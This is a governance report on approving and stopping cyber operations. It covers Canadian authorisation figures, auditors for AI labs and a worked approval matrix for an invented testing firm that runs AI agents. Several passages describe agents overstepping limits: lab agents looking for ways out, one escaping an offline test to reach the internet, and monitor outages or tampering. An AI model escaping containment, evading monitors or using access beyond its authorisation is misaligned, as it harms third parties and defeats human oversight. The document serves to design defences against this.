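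### How many authorisations?

Canada's defence minister issued one authorisation for active cyber operations in 2019, one in 2020, two in 2021 and three in 2022, plus one for defensive operations each year. In the year to March 2026, the minister again issued three active authorisations and one defensive, according to the *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026*.

These figures don't show how many operations took place, because each authorisation can support several. When NSIRA asked for permission to publish the numbers of operations approved and carried out in 2022, CSE refused, saying this would harm national security and international relations. An adversary might learn something from the exact number, but CSE could perhaps publish a range, such as 10 to 50, after a delay of a year or two. Without even a range, the public can't tell how many operations each ministerial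 authorisation typically covers.

### Do approvers exercise judgement?

As with the US casualty limits, a low refusal rate may mean that the approver signs everything or that staff send only strong cases. With few requests, the rate is weak evidence of how the approver decides. If decisions are independent, an approver who refuses one request in 20 on average has about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of refusing none of four requests, and about an 18% chance of refusing none of 33.

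Partial approvals are more informative than outright refusals. From 2021 to 2025, Canada's Intelligence Commissioner reviewed 33 of CSE's intelligence and cybersecurity authorisations, refusing none outright but approving six only in part. In one of the six, the commissioner excluded one class of activity because it was outside the law and another because it was too broad (Office of the Intelligence Commissioner, 2024).

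The commissioner made 33 remarks in 2025, across 14 decisions about CSE and the security service, and tracks how the agencies respond. After earlier remarks, CSE changed its wording to tell the minister that it "will", rather than "may", incidentally acquire information about Canadians. An agency should likewise count the requests that an approver narrows, returns for more information or approves with new conditions, and those that staff withdraw.

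It could also test its approvers by occasionally giving them a made-up package with a serious flaw, such as an address that belongs to a clinic. An approver who signs three of these in a row needs help or should be replaced. Ministers might object to spending time on fictitious operations, but the method would suit officers who approve an agent's actions every day. They should know about the tests, and separate software must prevent anyone from carrying out the fictitious operations.

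Review times are useful mainly at the extremes. An officer who approves a 60-page package two minutes after receiving it probably hasn't read it. A long delay may mean careful reading or a backlog. The Intelligence Commissioner received one authorisation on 7 March 2024 and decided on 4 April. Global Affairs Canada has five business days to assess the foreign policy risk of each cyber operation, and NSIRA planned to check whether that was enough for a meaningful assessment. For an agent's requests, the agency should watch for approval times that get shorter through the night, and for an officer who spends no longer on a request to delete files than on a request to list them.

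Error reports are harder to interpret. CSE recorded 200 operational compliance incidents in 2025–26, of which 186 involved information related to Canadians. A rise in the total could mean worse conduct or better detection, and an agency that reports no errors may not be looking for them. It is more useful to know who found each error and how long it took to find.

From 2020 to 2023, CSE shared some information with foreign partners without removing details about Canadians. The commissioner was satisfied with CSE's later investigation and safeguards, but three years is a long time for such a mistake to continue. The commissioner recommended that CSE adopt a policy on when to tell the public about such incidents. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to inform a person of a serious error that affected them when telling them is in the public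 interest.

Langevin wanted measures of success beyond the number of operations. Comparing predicted and actual harm could also help assess approvers, because one who keeps accepting bad estimates is not exercising much judgement.

### Auditors for AI companies

AI laboratories that test offensive capabilities have had few outside checks of this kind. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

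Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It is not yet clear whether they will cover who may approve, stop or restart a cyber test. They should, because these decisions contributed to the incidents of summer 2026. An auditor should be able to find out in a few minutes who approved a restart like OpenAI's in July, and why.

The auditor should choose which tests to examine. If one approval in 50 has a serious flaw, a random sample of 30 from a large number of approvals has about a 45% chance of including at least one flawed approval, and a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance. It makes sense to examine every test that had internet access or ended in an emergency stop, and to sample the rest.

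The companies will presumably pay their own auditors, who may hesitate to criticise a client they want to keep. Listed companies reduce this problem by having a committee of independent directors hire and dismiss the financial auditor. An AI company could do the same, and let its auditor report a serious problem to the government without first asking the managers who approved the test.

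## A worked approval matrix

An approval matrix is a table that names the approver and limits for each of an organisation's classes of action. A team leader should be able to find the right row in under a minute, even at night with a client on the phone.

The matrix below is for Larkfield Security, an invented US company with 60 staff. Larkfield tests clients' systems, runs agents in its own laboratory and belongs to the federal programme of August 2026. The limits and figures are illustrative, and a real company would have to set its own with a lawyer's help.

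Larkfield has four testing teams, each with a leader. The head of operations is the senior approver. The head of security protects the company's own network and laboratory and has no sales target. A duty officer is always on shift.

| Class of action | Legal authority | Approver | Limits and expiry | What the agent may do alone | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan a client's systems | Written consent from whoever controls each system | A leader from another team | Listed addresses; 30 days | The whole scan, at an agreed speed | Anyone at Larkfield or the client |
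| 2. Break into a client's systems | As row 1 | A leader from another team | Listed systems; no deletions; five days | Choose its steps; use passwords it finds, but only on listed systems | Anyone at Larkfield or the client |
| 3. Run a test that could interrupt a client's business | As row 1, plus the manager whose work might stop | Head of operations | One system at a time, in agreed hours; one day | Propose steps; a person approves each one | Anyone at Larkfield or the client |
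| 4. Contain an intruder on Larkfield's network | Larkfield's control of the network | Head of security, by standing authorisation | Larkfield's machines only; three months | Disconnect an office computer or account | Duty officer or head of security |
| 5. Test an agent offline in the laboratory | Larkfield's control of the laboratory | A team leader, once the head of security confirms the isolation | Simulated targets; 48 hours | Anything inside the simulation | Anyone at Larkfield; software |
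| 6. Test an agent with internet access | As row 5 | Heads of operations and security | 20 agents; listed download sites; eight hours, with a person watching | Download tools; attack simulated targets | Anyone at Larkfield; software |
| 7. Copy data from a foreign criminal server | The government's authority | Both federal directors in writing, after the head of operations and general counsel agree to ask | Named server and folders; 400 actions; seven days | Log in, list files and copy the named ones | Anyone at Larkfield; the government; software |
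| 8. Disrupt a foreign criminal server | The government's authority, under a separate package | As row 7, with the chief executive also agreeing to ask | One server, checked that day; 24 hours | Look, but change nothing; a person approves each change | Anyone at Larkfield; the government; software |
| 9. Enter any other system | None | Nobody | No exceptions | Nothing | Anyone at Larkfield |

If an action fits two rows, the stricter row applies. Every approver has a named deputy, and nobody approves their own package. After a stop, the row's approver decides whether to restart. If an agent has left the laboratory, the head of security and the chief executive must both agree to a restart.

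### Why the rows differ

Scanning has a speed limit because a fast scan can crash old equipment. The leader who approves a break-in comes from another team because the team running the test wants it to go ahead. In row 3 a person approves each step because the client's plant manager may know that a particular machine won't restart properly, and the agent probably won't know this.

Only row 4 limits who may stop the work. Halting an attack usually makes people safer, but halting containment can let an intruder back in.

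The laboratory rows assume that the agent will look for a way out. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and recommends single-use equipment and a strict list of permitted network addresses. Larkfield checks the isolation before each offline test because several laboratories had wrongly believed their tests were offline.

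Row 6 lets one approval cover 20 agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies' guidance allows one risk assessment to cover several runs, but leaders must be satisfied with the risk before the runs start. Software stops the agents in rows 5 to 8 if their monitor fails, even if they seem to be behaving well. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance calls for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering.

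In rows 7 and 8, Larkfield decides only whether to ask for approval, because joining the programme gave it no authority to act. The general counsel has to agree, partly because a later prosecution could expose the company's tools and staff in federal court, as Crowell & Moring point out. Copying and disrupting need separate packages so that Larkfield knows what is on a server before it proposes to switch it off.

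Row 9 lets the duty officer refuse a request without phoning anyone. If it named the chief executive as approver, someone would eventually ask the chief executive to approve such a request.

### Three questions from one client

A furniture retailer orders its yearly test of 40 machines in its offices. Its chief information officer has signed the consent, and Larkfield has checked that the retailer controls all 40. A leader from another team approves the test under row 2, and the agent starts that evening. The decision doesn't need to go higher because the retailer has accepted the risk and can keep trading if one of these machines fails. The most likely mistake is a wrong address, so the approver should spend most of the review checking the address list.

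The retailer then asks Larkfield to add its online shop to the test. The shop runs on a server that a small hosting company shares among seven customers. The approver excludes the shop until the hosting company consents in writing, but lets the rest of the test continue. The retailer can consent to an attack on its own shop, but not on the server or the other six customers' sites. If the hosting company agrees only to a test of the shop's pages, the agent gets access only to those pages. Larkfield's sales staff may complain about the delay, but a dispute with the other six customers would be much worse than a few days' wait.

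On the third night the agent finds a spreadsheet on a listed file server. It contains a password for the outside company that runs the retailer's payroll. The agent must not try the password. It records where the password was found, tells the team leader and carries on with the listed machines.

The team leader can't approve the login either, because the payroll company controls that service and hasn't agreed to a test. Larkfield tells the retailer the same day, since an intruder could have found the spreadsheet too. The retailer should change the password whether or not it works, although a successful login would make Larkfield's report more impressive. If the password had been for another account on the file server, the agent could have used it without asking.

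### A laboratory agent reaches the internet

At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, an agent in an offline test sends data to an address outside the laboratory. Software ends the run and cuts the laboratory's connection. The duty officer then stops every test that uses the same model or equipment, without waiting for permission. The original approval no longer applies because it covered only an offline test.

Larkfield next has to find out what the agent reached. According to National Law Review, the agencies recommend cancelling any credentials it obtained, rebuilding the affected systems and notifying everyone whose systems it compromised, even if it only passed through them. They also advise having people verify the key facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family.

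The notices should go out within hours, before Larkfield fully understands what happened. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, complains about how long victims have waited. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and Google took about four months to confirm another. Even a short message with the time and the agent's address would let a server's owner check the logs.

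NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by planting instructions in text that the agent read. This distinction is useful for studying why agents misbehave, but a duty officer can't make it while an incident is under way. Larkfield's rule therefore requires a stop whatever the cause.

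If a technician had found the connection open before any agent used it, this would have been a near miss. The agencies recommend setting criteria and severity scores for near misses too. Larkfield would still stop the affected tests, but no agent would have left the laboratory, so a team leader could restart them under row 5 once the head of security had reconfirmed the isolation.

After a real escape, the restart is slower. The head of security replays the incident to check that the new barriers would have caught it, and the chief executive signs a record of the remaining risk, though some would rather leave this to technical staff. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the federal guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart.

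### The hospital's server

The federal directors have approved a package to disconnect a foreign server that a fraud gang uses. A check on the morning of the operation shows the gang's software still running at the approved address. The agent logs in, lists the folders and finds a hospital's admission records.

The operator refuses to approve the disconnection, and Larkfield immediately notifies the National Coordination Center, which runs the programme. The gang has probably hijacked a machine that belongs to the hospital, so the morning's check was accurate but didn't establish who owned the server. The directors approved disrupting a criminal server, but disconnecting a hospital's server could delay someone's treatment.

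The White House memorandum requires this notice both because the operation has gone beyond what the directors approved and because Larkfield has reason to believe it may cause death or serious injury.

Leaving is also risky. An agent would normally remove its tools at once, but even a small change to this server might interrupt a service that the wards depend on. The agent should therefore change nothing until the operator and the centre agree on how to withdraw. Larkfield should also isolate any patient records it has copied and follow the programme's rules limiting what it keeps.

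Larkfield's chief executive can't decide that the gang does enough harm to justify going ahead. Only the directors can approve another operation, and they would need a new package. Warning the hospital through the police in its own country would probably be better, so that its staff can remove the gang's software at a safe time.

### A request to strike back

At 11 p.m. another client phones to say that attackers are encrypting its files. A Larkfield tester has traced the attackers' commands to a server abroad. An agent could probably take that server offline within minutes, and the client's chief executive is willing to sign anything.

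The duty officer refuses under row 9. Neither the client nor Larkfield can consent on behalf of the server's owner, and Larkfield's membership of the programme doesn't authorise this operation because the directors haven't approved it. The refusal applies whether the tester floods the server with traffic, plants malware on it or quietly logs in.

The duty officer can still offer a lot of help inside the client's own network. The memorandum expressly leaves companies free to do other lawful defensive work. With the client's consent, Larkfield can disconnect machines, block traffic to the attackers' server, save evidence for the police and set up decoys. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers' agents to run into fake systems and tripwires because the agents currently favour speed over stealth, Help Net Security reports.

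Larkfield may lose the client by refusing, and a quick strike might have saved some files. But ransomware often encrypts files on the victim's own machines, so the encryption might have continued after the attackers' server went down. In the morning Larkfield can start preparing a package for the directors.

### The approver's week

Before it had a matrix, Larkfield sent every package to the head of operations. Reviewing twelve packages a week at three hours each took 36 hours, which left four hours of a 40-hour week for everything else. Under the matrix, team leaders review the packages for routine client tests and offline laboratory tests. The head of operations reviews only the remaining quarter, three packages a week, which takes nine hours.

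The other 27 hours of review pass to the four team leaders, who will each spend almost seven hours a week on it if they take equally long over each package. Larkfield has to allow for that time, or the team leaders will review packages in the gaps between other jobs.

The saving also means less experienced people check most of the work. Over 50 weeks, the team leaders approve 450 packages. Suppose 2% of these, or nine packages, contain a serious flaw, such as an address that belongs to someone else. If the head of operations would catch 80% of the flaws and the team leaders catch 50%, the number missed rises from 1.8 to 4.5 a year. Larkfield therefore saves 1,350 hours of senior time but carries out two or three more flawed operations a year.

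That is probably a reasonable trade-off for these rows. A network filter limits the damage from many mistakes, and the packages that could do the most harm still go to a higher approver. The head of operations would be unlikely to catch 80% of the flaws while reading for 36 hours a week. The trade-off would look much worse if a flawed package could shut down a hospital.

Putting a package in the wrong row is a bigger danger. A test that could stop a client's production line belongs in row 3, but a hurried team might describe it as an ordinary break-in. The head of operations should read one of the nine lower packages each week, chosen at random, which brings the total to 12 hours. This would find only about one seriously flawed package a year, so Larkfield should also escalate any package that mentions a hospital, a utility or a shared server.

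An AI model could help find those packages. Larkfield should let it send extra packages to the head of operations, but never let it withhold one. As the company grows, it will be tempted to let the model do more. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the research group METR, told Congress in October 2026 that AI developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is so much data to read. The federal guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone.

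### Rehearsing the matrix

Larkfield should rehearse the matrix before using it, because people may agree with every row and still expect someone else to act. IASME's *Turning chaos into confidence* describes an exercise in which some participants assumed that other people were responsible for escalating the incident.

The standard US guide, *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), is 20 years old but still useful. It distinguishes a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through a scenario, from a functional exercise, in which they carry out their duties in a simulation. It uses "test" only for equipment. Larkfield needs a tabletop exercise to find out whether people agree on who decides, a functional exercise to find out whether they can make those decisions under pressure, and a test of the stop button.

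Senior and operational staff have different responsibilities, so they should hold separate tabletop exercises before holding one together. Grance and colleagues suggest two to four hours for senior staff and up to eight for operational staff. They recommend a short scenario because people tend to argue about the details of a long one. They also advise starting to plan at least a month ahead and writing the evaluation criteria before the exercise.

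The matrix must be finished before the exercise. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Effective steps to cyber exercise creation* warns against using an exercise to create a plan. Larkfield's players shouldn't see the planners' notes, because they would learn little from a forged approval they had read about beforehand. CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) is likewise for planners only.

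Larkfield's exercise gives the players three problems. In the first, a client's production line is idle for one night only, and the head of operations is on a plane. The players should contact the named deputy. If the deputy doesn't answer, they should wait for the next idle night. They fail if somebody signs for the head of operations or decides that a team leader's approval is enough because the client is in a hurry.

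The second problem is a forged approval. During a simulated federal operation, an email in the directors' names, with an invalid digital signature, adds a second server. The control software should reject it, and the operator should phone the National Coordination Center on a number Larkfield already has, not the one in the email. In a harder version, the signature is valid but belongs to an office with no right to approve the operation.

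NCSC recommends starting every exercise message with the word "EXERCISE" three times, so that nobody mistakes it for a real one. Larkfield should mark the genuine approvals and the forgery in the same way, or the label will reveal which one is forged. It should also sign practice approvals with separate keys that its live systems reject, so that a practice approval can't start a real attack.

The third problem is a dispute over scope. A client has consented to a test of "the Dayton office network", and the agent finds a server there that carries a sister company's name. The team leader thinks the server is in scope, the general counsel disagrees, and the client's contact isn't answering. The server should stay off limits until someone who controls it consents. The planners should watch whether the agent leaves it alone during the dispute.

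The stop button needs more trials than the people do. If it fails one time in ten, it still has a 73% chance (0.9³) of working in all three parts of the exercise, but only about a 4% chance of working 30 times in a row. Thirty trials on a simulated network might take an afternoon. Some should take place while the agent is busy or the monitor is offline.

Any of these results should send the matrix back for revision:

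| Result | What is probably wrong |
|---|---|
| Someone starts or continues an operation without a valid approval | The matrix allows a way round the approver, or the software doesn't enforce it |
| Two people read the same row and name different approvers | The wording is unclear |
| Nobody can reach an approver or deputy within 15 minutes | The row needs another deputy |
| The operator acts on the forged approval | The matrix doesn't explain how to check one |
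| The agent works on the disputed server during the argument | The matrix doesn't make clear that a disputed system is off limits |
| An agent is still running a minute after someone orders a stop | The person with the right to stop it lacks the means |
| The players succeed only because one experienced colleague knows the answer | The answer isn't in the matrix |

A single person's slip may call for training rather than a change to a row, so Larkfield should do a root cause analysis before changing one. FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020), part of the US government's guidance on exercises, includes this analysis among its methods. It also recommends corrective actions that are specific, measurable and time-bound. "The head of operations adds a second deputy to row 3 by Friday, and the duty officer phones both deputies to check their numbers" would meet that standard, but "Improve communication"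 would not.

Each correction needs an owner, and Larkfield should make the corrections before its next exercise, as NCSC advises. It should then repeat the part that failed, with different details so that players can't rely on memory. Grance and colleagues recommend new exercises after changes to the organisation or the plan. Larkfield should also repeat the functional exercise whenever it replaces the model behind its agents.
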